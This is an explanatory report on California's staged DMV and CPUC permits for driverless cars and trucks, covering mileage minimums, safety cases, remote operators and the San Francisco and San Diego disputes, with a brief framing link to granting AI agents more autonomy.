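# Tiered permits for driverless vehicles, and what they suggest for widening the autonomy of AI agents

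## What it means to permit a car without a driver

A driverless car travels on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. An automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, performs the whole driving task. Taxi and ride-hailing services already use these systems in several American cities, including Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Congressional Research Service, *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*, 2026).

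Ordinary driving law requires a licensed human driver, whom the state tests and whose license it can take away. A driverless car has no driver to test, so states instead give the company permission to use a particular system in particular conditions. California's legislature also had to broaden the meaning of "operator". Under the state's vehicle code, which LegalFix's *Section 38750* (2019) reproduces, the operator of a car with an empty driver's seat is the person who causes the technology to engage.

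People who work with AI agents face a similar decision. These agents are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money. Someone has to decide how much an agent may do without human approval, what record would justify allowing more, and what would justify allowing less. California's regulators have been making such decisions about cars on public roads since 2014.

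### The driving task and the upper levels of automation

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated vehicle may use the state's public roads. It sets out its working definitions in the *Order to Adopt*, the text of the regulation that took its present form in April 2026.

The DMV defines the dynamic driving task as everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. This includes steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road and classifying what is on it, reacting, planning the next maneuver, and signaling to others with lights, horn or gestures. It does not include choosing the destination or scheduling the trip, so a passenger who types an address into an app is not driving.

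SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles of the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. At Levels 1 and 2, a human drives with the system's help. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged.

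At Level 3, conditional automation, the system drives in limited conditions and a human has to take over when prompted. Older SAE wording, which Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reprints, calls this prompt a "request to intervene", and SAE International's *Automated Driving* defines it as a notification that the human should promptly begin or resume driving. Carmakers have sold a few Level 3 cars since 2021. A Level 4 system also drives only in certain conditions, but it doesn't need a human to respond, and the car may not need a steering wheel. No company has deployed a Level 5 system, which would drive on every road and in all weather that a human driver could manage.

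The important distinction for a driverless permit is between Levels 3 and 4, because a Level 3 system needs a person who can take over. California therefore requires any company that wants to test with an empty driver's seat to certify that its system is Level 4 or 5.

SAE levels are based on the part each party is designed to play, whatever happens in practice, so a regulator cannot use them to judge how well a system drives. A Level 4 system that handles its own failures badly is still Level 4. A Level 4 car also stays at Level 4 when the company removes the trained person at the wheel. Running the car with nobody in it requires a different permission, and SAE's scale includes no guidance on when to grant it.

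### An ordinary trip

Suppose a woman in a California city books a car at nine on a weekday evening to take her three miles to the train station.

The trip has to fall inside what regulators call the operational design domain, the conditions in which the company designed the system to work. These can include area, road type, speed, weather and time of day. Suppose this system's domain covers city streets in her district at any hour but excludes freeways and dense fog, so the car takes the surface route. Before driverless testing, the company must tell the DMV which common conditions its system cannot handle reliably and how the system will safely disengage if it encounters them.

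In a company's first stage, a safety driver sits at the wheel. The DMV calls this person an "autonomous vehicle test driver", a licensed person who watches both the road and the system and can take over immediately. California's permits use the term "drivered" for this arrangement and "driverless" when the driver's seat is empty.

Halfway to the station, a road crew has closed the street, and a worker is waving cars through a gap on the wrong side of the cones. The system cannot interpret the scene and requests help. A remote assistant in an operations center looks at the camera feeds and advises the car to use the gap, or gives it a new goal, such as a different street. The system still does all the steering and braking. If the assistant steered the car through the gap in real time, they would be a remote driver.

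In the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a single "remote operator" could also drive the car. The 2026 regulation separates remote drivers from remote assistants and sets stricter requirements for the driver, who needs a DMV permit, three years of continuous licensing and a nearly clean driving record. A remote assistant needs a valid license, plus training and certification for each type of request. Both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop.

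California calls a car driverless if no one is in the driver's seat, even if someone is steering it remotely. Anyone comparing two driverless fleets would therefore want to know how often people intervened remotely, and in what role.

A mile further on, the car runs into thick fog. It is still on its route but has left its operating domain, and nobody on board can take over. The system must now perform the fallback, which means bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A parking space would qualify, and so, on the wording of the definition, might a stop in the traffic lane. Stopping is usually safer than driving on when the system cannot handle the conditions, but not if the car is blocking a fire engine. The DMV separately tracks the most troublesome cases as "vehicle immobilizations",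 in which a driverless car stops in an active lane and cannot continue, so that somebody has to retrieve it or a human has to drive it, on the spot or remotely. Companies with driverless testing permits must report these every month.

### Who regulates what

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates the car as a product. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover such things as brake hoses, mirrors and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). NHTSA uses its main powers afterward, to investigate defects and require recalls.

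Many of these standards assume a driver with a steering wheel and pedals. Most Level 4 cars have kept both and so comply. A company that wants to leave them out can ask for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, an exemption for 2,500 vehicles over two years, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026), a sharply critical account, reported in September that Tesla had refused to take part in the exemption process for its Cybercab and that NHTSA was investigating its cars in Austin.

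No federal standard yet covers how competently an automated system drives. The US Department of Transportation promised the first ones in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, of September 3, 2026. Fischer (2026) notes in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that NHTSA was still preparing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which comes before any draft rule.

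This gap leaves room for the states. Where a federal standard covers an aspect of vehicle performance, a state may set its own standard only if it is identical. That restriction does not apply where no federal standard is in effect. States also license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and set insurance rules, and they now regulate automated vehicles as well. By February 2026, 43 states had enacted legislation on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service. Requirements vary widely. Arizona accepts a company's written statement, Texas has required state authorization for commercial operation since May 2026, and Washington, DC, still did not allow automated vehicles to operate without a driver in summer 2026.

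Some states also regulate paid rides. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them, and a DMV permit does not replace any other permit the company's business requires.

In practice these powers overlap. State traffic law covers running a red light, but Fischer points out that federal officials may also treat a violation as evidence of a safety defect. In its 2017 *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Legislatures*, NHTSA urged states to leave the safety design and performance of automated driving systems solely to the federal transportation department. But California now requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its stated use, and the DMV probably can't review one without judging design and performance.

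The division of powers could still change. In a letter that Holland & Knight (2026) quoted in July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for a voluntary federal pilot program with authority to override state laws, but the department's September strategy kept the existing division. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, overriding the states would require an act of Congress. The SELF DRIVE Act would override them for passenger cars, but the transportation package that advanced in the House in the spring did not include it.

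### From the 2012 statute to the 2026 rules

California's governor approved Senate Bill 1298 on September 25, 2012, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012). The law allows companies to test with a licensed driver who sits in the driver's seat, monitors the car and can take over immediately. A company needs the DMV's approval for anything beyond that, and the legislature gave the DMV until January 1, 2015 to write the rules for applications. Under the code as it stood in 2019, the DMV may require a driver even when a company applies to run cars without one, if its review finds that safety requires it.

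The rules for testing with a safety driver took effect in September 2014. The rules for driverless testing and for deployment, which in California means operation on public roads outside a testing program, came more than three years after the deadline. CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* gives April 2, 2018 as the first day the DMV could issue permits for either. By then, fifty manufacturers held permits to test with a driver.

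The rewritten rules won approval on April 28, 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company begins with a safety driver, moves to driverless testing and only then applies for commercial deployment. It must meet mileage requirements and provide a safety case along the way. The DMV also opened the program to vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which the earlier rules excluded. The Teamsters union sued over that change in the summer, alleging that the department had not properly analyzed the economic and human costs of automated trucking.

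### The dimensions of permission

Removing the human from the driver's seat is only one way to widen a permit. The 2026 regulation lists the changes for which a company testing driverless cars must file a new application, and the restrictions that the DMV may impose after an incident. Together with the rules on passengers, these lists give the following dimensions along which a permit can vary.

| Dimension | Treatment in California's testing rules |
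|---|---|
| Supervision | The company starts with a safety driver and needs a separate permit for an empty seat. The DMV can require a person in the car again under certain conditions. |
| Area | New geographic areas need an application. The DMV can shrink the area. |
| Road type | A new type of roadway needs an application. |
| Speed | Raising the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour needs an application. |
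| Weather | Removing or changing a restricted condition on the permit needs an application. |
| Hours | Changing the days or hours of operation needs an application. The DMV can cut the hours. |
| Fleet size | Adding vehicles needs an application. The DMV can reduce the daily fleet in an area. |
| Passengers | Members of the public may ride in test vehicles. |
| Fares | The company may not charge those passengers or receive compensation for the ride. |

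A company can be far along one dimension and barely started on another. A company allowed to run five empty cars on quiet streets at night has permission to operate without a driver, but on far fewer streets and with far fewer cars than a company running five hundred cars with safety drivers across a whole city. The dimensions also interact, so a system that has driven on city streets in fog and on freeways in clear weather has not shown that it can drive on a freeway in fog.

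The DMV's list of changes that need an application does not include a new version of the driving software. A company must apply before adding a different make or model of car, and it must report the software version of each test vehicle when it identifies the vehicle to the department. The driving system can therefore change while its permit for driverless testing stays the same. The Congressional Research Service raises a related difficulty with safety records, because companies update these systems often and an updated system may perform differently from the version that drove the earlier miles.

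## The California DMV's three permits

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs three DMV permits, which it applies for in order: drivered testing, driverless testing and deployment. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the testing rules, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the deployment rules.

The 2018 rules had the same three permits but did not require companies to drive a minimum mileage or submit a safety case. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains the April 2025 draft, which introduced both requirements. The *Final Statement of Reasons* explains what the department changed over the following year, often after companies objected.

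An imaginary company, Larkspur, can show how the steps fit together. It wants to run ten electric hatchbacks as driverless taxis in central Sacramento, at any hour, on city streets but not freeways.

### Testing with a safety driver

Larkspur starts by testing its cars on private ground. The tests must simulate, under controlled conditions, each intended operating domain as closely as practicable, and Larkspur must reasonably conclude that the cars are safe to operate in those domains before it uses public roads. It then applies to the DMV and pays $3,600, which covers up to ten cars and twenty test drivers. It must also show, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance, that it could pay $5 million in damages for deaths, injuries and damaged property.

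The application lists each car's make, model, identification number, license plate and software version. The California DMV knows that the software will soon change, and calls the version number a "marker in time" that helps it look for regressions when a company updates its software after an incident.

Each test driver also needs a DMV permit. The driver must have held a license for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that hurt anyone, and must have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. Larkspur has to teach its drivers what the system can and cannot do, and have them practice recovering from hazardous situations. Drivers should have more experience when the system is less mature.

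The DMV tells Larkspur within ten business days whether it has received all the documents, then reviews their contents. It has set no deadline for this review because, it says, every application is different. It must give the company a reasonable chance to correct any deficiency before refusing the permit.

The permit lets Larkspur test on any public road in California for two years, after which it can apply to renew. The draft would have cut the term to one year to make companies return to the DMV more often, but the DMV kept the two-year term after companies objected. The DMV's rules also let Larkspur carry members of the public, as long as the rides are free.

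Every month Larkspur reports its autonomous miles and its hard braking. The DMV counts a hard-braking event if the car's speed drops by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour) while it slows at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. Larkspur also reports each time a test driver took over because of a system failure.

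That last count is new. Companies previously reported every "disengagement", meaning any deactivation of the autonomous mode, and the industry opposed a plan to expand those reports. The California DMV agreed that disengagements include routine and precautionary takeovers and are a poor measure of safety. It now counts only takeovers that follow a malfunction which keeps the system from driving reliably. A company must report such a takeover even if a simulation suggests that nothing would have happened without it. But the company decides whether a takeover followed a malfunction or was merely precautionary, and a company that classifies more takeovers as precautionary will report a better record.

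### The safety case

Larkspur has to describe its safety case in its first application and again in every application for a new permit or a wider one. The case has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, but the California DMV sets no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk.

The evidence must cover five areas. Functional safety is about what happens when a component fails. Safety of the intended function is about hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as when a camera works as designed but cannot pick out a pedestrian in dark clothes. Artificial intelligence safety is about risks particular to machine learning. The other two areas are cybersecurity and operational safety, which covers how the company runs its vehicles from day to day.

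The description must also address fourteen elements that the DMV took from the best practices of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Four of the elements do not apply while a safety driver is at the wheel.

| Element | What the company describes | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | How the system will serve the public, who will encounter it, the expected fleet size and the likely hazards | All |
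| Operating domain | The conditions in which the system is designed to work | Driverless testing and deployment |
| System design | How the main parts of the system interact, leaving out proprietary details | All |
| Vehicle integration | Changes to the original vehicle and their effect on its safety features | All |
| Validation and verification | How the company tests the system, makes sure the tests are complete and deals with failed ones | All |
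| Human-machine interaction | How the vehicle communicates with people where safety depends on it | All |
| Safety management | Safety policy, promotion, risk management and assurance, with examples of incidents and how the company handled them | All |
| Fleet maintenance | How the company tracks damage and inspections, and returns vehicles to service | All |
| Remote operations | When a car calls for help, how fast people respond, what they can see, the delay in the link and their training | Driverless testing and deployment |
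| Incident response | Rehearsals, information sharing and investigation of root causes | All |
| Response after a crash | Support for the people involved, and collection of crash data | All |
| First responders | How police, firefighters and medical crews can deal with the vehicle safely | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Cybersecurity | Security goals and the method for managing threats | All |
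| Misuse | Guidance for passengers and users, and the system's response to misuse | Driverless testing and deployment |

A company that considers an element irrelevant must justify leaving it out. How much the company must disclose varies by element. For remote operations, it must give the average and maximum delay between the car and the remote assistant. For validation and verification, the description "may" explain how the tests cover unsafe scenarios, including ones nobody has yet identified. The company has the most freedom in this element, which is arguably the core of the argument.

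The California DMV judges the safety case and may consult outside experts, though nothing obliges it to do so for any particular application. When companies worried about their trade secrets, the DMV answered that contracts bind these experts to confidentiality. It added that state law encourages it to consult specialists when writing the rules, and argued that judging compliance takes the same expertise.

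The DMV acknowledges that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so reviewers have none to judge the safety case against, and each company names the standards and methods it has used. The company describes how its evidence supports the argument but does not have to submit all of it, which the DMV expects to be "highly technical and voluminous". Reviewers can request more. The DMV's draft also called for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to the elements, but the adopted definition does not include them. The DMV also dropped a proposal that companies report material changes to the safety case within ten business days, after companies objected that "material" was unclear and the filings burdensome.

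In its explanation of the draft, the DMV said it would check whether a company's safety case was complete when the company applied, and would consult the safety case again after incidents. It said this approach preserved "the self-certification model". The review is therefore more demanding than a signed promise, but much of its rigor depends on which questions the DMV's reviewers know to ask.

### Driverless testing

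Larkspur can apply to remove the driver once its fleet has driven 50,000 miles in autonomous mode on public roads under the drivered permit. If each of its ten cars drives 100 miles a day, that takes fifty days. The miles must be spread throughout the operating domain, so Larkspur can't drive them all on one quiet avenue at noon. But the DMV sets no minimum number of miles at night, in rain or in any particular district, and the count does not restart when Larkspur changes its software.

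Larkspur submits its total mileage and one year's record of system failures, collisions and hard braking. The mileage can include earlier years of testing, so a reviewer who wants to calculate the rate of these events must first match the two periods.

Larkspur must explain how its cars reach a minimal risk condition, and how they will come to a controlled stop if the system fails too badly to reach one. It must monitor every car continuously over a redundant communications network and explain what happens if the link weakens or drops. It must also certify that the cars are designed to obey traffic law and that they meet federal safety standards or have an exemption.

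Many of the remaining requirements concern people outside the company. Larkspur must notify the city of Sacramento in writing of its operating domain, the roads it will use, the starting date, the hours and the number of cars. The DMV does not require the city's consent.

Police, fire and medical crews get a First Responder Interaction Plan, which explains how to tell whether the car is driving itself, cut its electrical power, help passengers out and move the car off the road. Larkspur must also offer them training. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) called for at least yearly updates to an earlier version of this plan. The 2025 draft would have made them quarterly, but the DMV settled on a yearly review after companies warned that frequent new versions could confuse the crews.

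Since July 1, 2026, companies applying for light-vehicle permits have also had to certify that staff who know a car's situation will answer an emergency line within 30 seconds. If emergency officials declare an area off limits, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

The drivered permit lets Larkspur send a car with a safety driver anywhere in the state, but the driverless permit limits a car without one to the domain listed on the permit. Larkspur must also keep its drivered permit valid for as long as it holds the driverless one, and it still can't charge for rides.

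### Where the mileage figures came from

The minimums depend on the kind of vehicle, and a company that wants to deploy driverless vehicles has to meet them twice.

| Vehicle | With a safety driver, before driverless testing | With an empty driver's seat, before deployment | Share required in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, under 10,001 pounds | 50,000 miles | 50,000 miles | All |
| Low-speed, with a top speed above 20 and up to 25 miles per hour | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles | All |
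| Heavy-duty, 10,001 pounds or more | 500,000 miles | 500,000 miles | At least 100,000 at each stage |

The California DMV based the figure for light vehicles on testing data from companies that had already received driverless testing permits. It chose the lower figure for low-speed vehicles, such as campus shuttles, because they run on more limited routes. For trucks, it looked at how far fleets had driven in other states, and it wanted a higher figure because trucks generally travel faster and farther.

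The DMV therefore based the minimum for light vehicles on what earlier successful applicants had done, not on a target crash rate. Separately, 50,000 miles provides little evidence about rare crashes. The DMV treats the figure as an entry requirement. It says it "will not solely rely on this minimum threshold" and decides each case on the whole application.

Light vehicles must drive all 50,000 of their required test miles in California because, the DMV argues, they will operate in dense, complicated places such as San Francisco. A company may submit results from Phoenix as extra evidence, but those miles don't count toward the minimum. Truck companies can count up to 400,000 miles driven outside California at each stage, since many already test on highways in other states. They must submit the same reports for those miles that California requires for in-state testing.

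The DMV adopted the draft's minimums for driverless testing unchanged and added an explanation of which out-of-state miles count. According to the California DMV, the other operating domain must be the same or comparable, with similar road types, speeds, lane use, climate, signs and markings. Miles on an interstate through the Arizona desert could well count toward testing on one through the Mojave, but miles on a two-lane mountain pass in winter probably would not.

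### Heavy trucks

In April 2026, California opened the same three permits to heavy trucks, which it had previously excluded. Before a company applies to deploy driverless trucks, its fleet must have driven at least a million autonomous miles, 200,000 of them in California.

The DMV now allows trucks, with restrictions on cargo and routes. They may not carry hazardous materials that require a warning placard, bulk liquids that require a tank endorsement, oversize loads that need a special permit, or household goods for a moving company. Driverless trucks must keep to specified legal routes, and they may use local roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, fuel stations and distribution centers. The draft would have made companies submit every one of those routes, but the DMV dropped that requirement after companies argued that the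 list would be too burdensome to maintain as they grew. The DMV says it may revisit the excluded cargoes as the technology progresses.

Operators of autonomous trucks must also meet obligations from ordinary trucking. According to the California DMV's announcement of the rules, test drivers and remote drivers must follow the limits on working hours, and the trucks must stop at Highway Patrol weigh stations.

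A truck company has an advantage over Larkspur in that it can earn money from freight before it has a deployment permit, provided it has the usual state permit for carrying goods. The DMV removed its ban on payment for carrying property during testing because automated trucks being tested in other states were already hauling commercial loads.

Passengers generally may not ride in heavy automated vehicles. Transit agencies, disability advocates and shuttle makers won an exception for buses under 14,001 pounds that hold no more than 15 people and that a public body or private university runs or helps to run.

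### Remote drivers and remote assistants

Larkspur's empty cars will sometimes need help from people elsewhere. Because a remote driver does the driving, the DMV requires each one to hold an individual permit and meet the same record requirements as a test driver. Larkspur must tell the DMV which driving tasks its remote drivers may perform and under what circumstances, and how it will guard against fatigue.

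The draft would also have required a permit for each remote assistant, a role the DMV described as critical to safe operation. Companies replied that assistants never perform the driving task. The DMV accepted this and added that requiring permits for people who frequently join and leave a company would be an unnecessary burden. The argument is reasonable but incomplete. When a car's software can't resolve a situation, an assistant can advise it to pull into a gap in traffic, and bad advice could contribute to a crash even though the assistant never touched the controls.

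The remaining requirements for assistants are a license, training and certification. Larkspur must teach them about the driving system, their tools and when to escalate a problem, and then assess what they have learned. It keeps a current record of who is certified for which type of request, so that the DMV can check after an incident whether the person who answered was certified for that request. An assistant trained to help a car past roadworks can't take a request about a flooded street without certification for it.

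Larkspur also has to describe how it decides the number of assistants on duty. The DMV sets no minimum ratio of assistants to cars and no maximum delay in the communications link. The ratio and the delay appear only in the company's own account. The same staffing rules apply after deployment.

### Deployment

Larkspur must drive another 50,000 autonomous miles, this time with nobody in the driver's seat, before it can apply to deploy. A carmaker that wants to sell a Level 3 car, which needs a person ready to take over, can skip driverless testing and apply to deploy after 50,000 miles with a test driver.

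The application costs $3,275. Larkspur submits an updated safety case and its record of miles, collisions and hard braking. It reports the past year's vehicle immobilizations instead of takeovers, because there is no longer a test driver to take over when the system fails.

Some of the certifications go further than those for testing. During driverless testing, Larkspur had to explain how its cars would cope with conditions outside their operating domain. Now it must certify that they are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside it. It must also commit to updating the software when traffic laws change and keeping its maps current, and certify that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads.

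A company that sells or leases its cars must also teach customers what the system can and cannot do, and tell them when updates are available. The system may not operate in a customer's car until the car has the latest safety and map updates.

The DMV has 30 business days to say whether the application is complete, and another 30 to notify Larkspur of deficiencies. The application expires if the company has not corrected them within a year of filing. Before approving cars that need no driver, the DMV must also give public notice and wait at least 30 days.

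The California DMV must approve the application if Larkspur has submitted everything and has done enough testing to satisfy the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Neither article provides for a DMV road test like the one new drivers must pass to get a license. The DMV bases its decision on the company's documents and whatever else it requests. If the DMV refuses, Larkspur has 60 days to request a hearing, which the director or another DMV official conducts.

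Larkspur's testing permits run for two years at a time, but a deployment permit lasts until Larkspur surrenders it or the DMV suspends or revokes it. Once approved for deployment, Larkspur reports every quarter instead of every month and no longer has to report hard braking. Its notice to Sacramento no longer has to state the number of cars. It can add more cars of an approved model without an amended permit, but would need one to take them onto the freeway.

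The DMV bans fares only during testing, so the ban no longer applies to Larkspur. But the 2026 rules did not change the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Larkspur may now run its driverless cars around Sacramento indefinitely, but it still needs the CPUC's permission to charge for rides.

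## The CPUC's permits for carrying and charging passengers

The CPUC licensed limousine firms and other "charter-party carriers" long before it dealt with automated cars. State law gives the agency authority over companies that transport people by motor vehicle for compensation, as Larkspur now wants to do in Sacramento. That authority does not cover rentals and leases, so a company that only leased automated cars to customers would deal only with the DMV.

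The DMV looks at how the car drives, while the CPUC looks at passengers' safety and access, such as whether a blind passenger can find the right car, who answers a call for help, and what happens when a hostile stranger approaches.

### Four permits

The CPUC set up two pilot programs in May 2018 (D.18-05-043) and added two deployment programs in November 2020 with its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (D.20-11-046). Each pair has one permit for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without.

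| | Pilot | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Drivered** | No fares and no shared rides. The company must first hold the DMV's drivered testing permit, and each car needs 30 days of drivered operation under it. | Fares and shared rides allowed. The company must first hold the DMV's deployment permit and attest to 30 days of operation on the road. |
| **Driverless** | No fares and no shared rides. The company must first hold the DMV's driverless testing permit, and each car needs 30 days of driverless operation under it. The company also submits a passenger safety plan. | Fares and shared rides allowed. The company must first hold the DMV's deployment permit and attest to 30 days of operation on the road. The company also submits a passenger safety plan. |

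In a shared ride, passengers from different parties travel together and split the fare. A company with a driverless pilot permit must also keep a communication link open between passengers and its remote staff throughout the ride, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

The pilots match the DMV's testing stages, so Larkspur would have needed a CPUC pilot permit for any free rides it gave the public while still testing.

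The CPUC's commissioners wanted a fleet to gain experience on California's roads before it carried passengers. The April 2018 draft of their *Decision Authorizing a Pilot Test Program for Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2018) called for 90 days of operation, which they cut to 30. Now that Larkspur has to drive 100,000 test miles before it can apply for deployment, the 30 days add little.

Companies took up the permits slowly. By November 2020, seven companies had held a drivered pilot permit and had together reported more than 600,000 autonomous miles, but none had yet received a driverless pilot permit. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, received the first driverless pilot permit in June 2021 and the first driverless deployment permit a year later.

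A company can hold several permits at once. Before August 2023, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had permits for drivered deployment and for a driverless pilot, according to the CPUC's resolution on the company. Waymo could therefore charge passengers for rides with a safety driver but not for rides without one.

### The passenger safety plan

The CPUC requires a passenger safety plan for both driverless permits. In the plan, a company must explain how it will handle situations that a taxi driver otherwise would, such as when a passenger falls ill, someone with a cane needs time to find the door, or a child tries to ride alone.

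For paid service, the company must explain in the plan how it will reduce the risks of riding without a driver and respond to danger inside or outside the car. It must teach passengers about the technology and make sure they can identify, enter and leave the car they ordered. Passengers must be able to contact the company during the ride and get a timely and complete answer, and the company must keep a record of their complaints and respond to them. If it offers shared rides, it must explain how it will prevent and respond to assault and harassment. These measures must also work for passengers with disabilities.

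According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), Waymo's latest plan, for example, lets riders sound the car's horn to find it and tap a prompt on the screen to signal an urgent problem. If a trip breaks down, support staff can send a replacement car. Account holders in California must be at least 18.

CPUC staff asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and passengers caught in a major disruption. Waymo described its age checks at sign-up, how it detects minors in the car, and its incident teams. The staff found this "responsive" and the plan complete. Their letter includes no target for how many unaccompanied children Waymo should detect and no limit on how long a stranded passenger may wait. Like the DMV with its safety case, the CPUC checks that a company has addressed each subject and can ask for more, but it has not set a level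 of performance the company must meet.

### Advice letters and protests

Larkspur applies for driverless deployment by sending the CPUC an advice letter. The commission modeled the procedure on its General Order 96-B, which governs requests from utilities and sorts advice letters into tiers.

A company first applies with a Tier 3 letter. Staff review it and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote. If Larkspur later wants to change its service in a way that would "materially affect the approaches" in its safety plan, it files a revised plan in a Tier 2 letter. Expanding into a new area counts as such a change even after the DMV has approved the area. Staff can approve a Tier 2 letter themselves because the commissioners have already settled the policy and staff need only decide whether the request falls within it.

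Anyone may protest within 20 days, but only on certain grounds. A protester can argue that:

- the company failed to give proper notice
- the request would break the law or a CPUC order, or has no basis in one
- the letter contains material errors or omissions
- the same request is already before the CPUC in a formal proceeding
- the matter needs a formal hearing or is otherwise unsuitable for an advice letter
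- the request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, provided the argument would not reopen an earlier order

Policy objections do not count if the request follows rules that the legislature or the CPUC has already made. A resident who protests only that Sacramento has too many robotaxis will therefore fail, whereas Larkspur's failure to include wheelchair users in its plan is a valid ground for protest.

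A protester who loses at staff level can ask the commissioners to review the approval, which stays in force during the review. Several protesters did this after staff approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles in March 2024. The commissioners upheld the approval that June.

### Quarterly reports

Companies report to the CPUC every quarter. At first, these reports mostly covered how companies used their cars. The 2018 decision required them to report how many miles each car drove during passenger service, how many miles it drove to reach pickups, how long it waited between trips and how many people were in it. Companies also had to count requests for accessible rides and how many went unmet because no suitable vehicle was available.

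In 2020 the commissioners added reporting requirements tied to four goals: passenger safety, access for all Californians including people with disabilities, better transportation for disadvantaged communities, and lower emissions. Deployment companies report where trips begin and end, what fuel the cars use, how well they serve disadvantaged areas, and how far the cars travel while waiting for a request, driving to a pickup, and carrying passengers. The public can read the reports, though companies may request redactions, which the CPUC may refuse, as Streetsblog SF's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020) explained.

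A researcher could use these figures to study whether robotaxis add traffic or neglect poor districts. The figures are much less useful for finding out how often a car stopped in front of a fire engine, which became the central complaint in San Francisco. The CPUC adopted new reporting requirements for all its programs in November 2024.

### San Francisco and the August 2023 vote

San Francisco's transportation agencies, the SFMTA and SFCTA, objected to the system early. Their *Application of San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* requested a rehearing of the 2020 decision. Streetsblog California reported that cities had wanted the right to approve automated service on their own streets, but the commissioners had refused because they feared conflicting local rules. The CPUC modified the decision in 2021 but still did not give cities that right.

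The dispute was most intense over two advice letters from December 2022. Waymo wanted to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. Cruise could already charge for some driverless rides and wanted to expand.

The city had recorded many problems with driverless cars on its streets. In a later filing against Waymo's approval, the SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency, wrote that the cars had driven over fire hoses and interfered with active emergency scenes. By August 7, 2023, they had impeded first responders more than 50 times. They had also blocked transit lines by stopping unexpectedly in unsafe places. In a statement after the vote, the Teamsters (2023) cited nearly 70 safety incidents that the city had reported over the past year.

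Neither count comes with the miles driven, so readers cannot calculate a rate or compare the cars with human drivers. But the counts point to a harm that crash statistics miss, since a car can stop in front of a fire engine without hitting anything.

The companies answered that their cars had a good safety record and that they had met the requirements of the 2020 decision. On August 10, 2023, the commissioners approved both applications by three votes to one, finding that Waymo had satisfied the 2020 requirements. The SFMTA complained that the commissioners had never considered whether those requirements were enough, given the evidence from the streets, and had not required Waymo to avoid such incidents or even to report them. The two positions are compatible, because the commissioners had applied their rules and those rules did not deal with blocked fire crews.

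San Francisco asked the CPUC on August 16 to suspend both approvals and applied for rehearings in September. In November the CPUC modified its Waymo resolution but left the permit in force. It stayed Cruise's expansion after the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

The city then challenged Waymo's permit in court. In 2025 a California appeal court upheld the permit in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*. The ruling means that the CPUC acted lawfully when it approved Waymo under the requirements it had set in 2020, despite the city's evidence. The case concerned the CPUC's resolution, not the DMV's permit, so the court did not decide whether Waymo's cars were safe on the road. The ruling does not prevent the CPUC from adopting stricter requirements.

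### What a city can do

San Diego's experience in 2026 shows how little a local protest can achieve. In January Waymo filed a Tier 2 letter for an expansion that included the city. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, protested. Its chief executive warned that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. The agency also argued that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade and that cities and counties should have a say in whether the service comes to them. Its taxi advisory committee filed a second protest about jobs and small businesses.

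Waymo replied that neither protester had found fault with its safety plan and that the CPUC had already rejected local vetoes. The CPUC staff agreed that the protests stated no proper grounds. They referred the concern about cars operating safely on public roads to the DMV, and the arguments about taxis and local control to a separate rulemaking. On August 14 they approved the letter, which gave Waymo the last permission it needed to start service in San Diego (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*).

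Cities have more power over airports, because a company needs the airport's consent to serve passengers there. San Francisco owns its international airport, so it can refuse Waymo a pickup spot at the terminal, even though it could not keep the company off Market Street.

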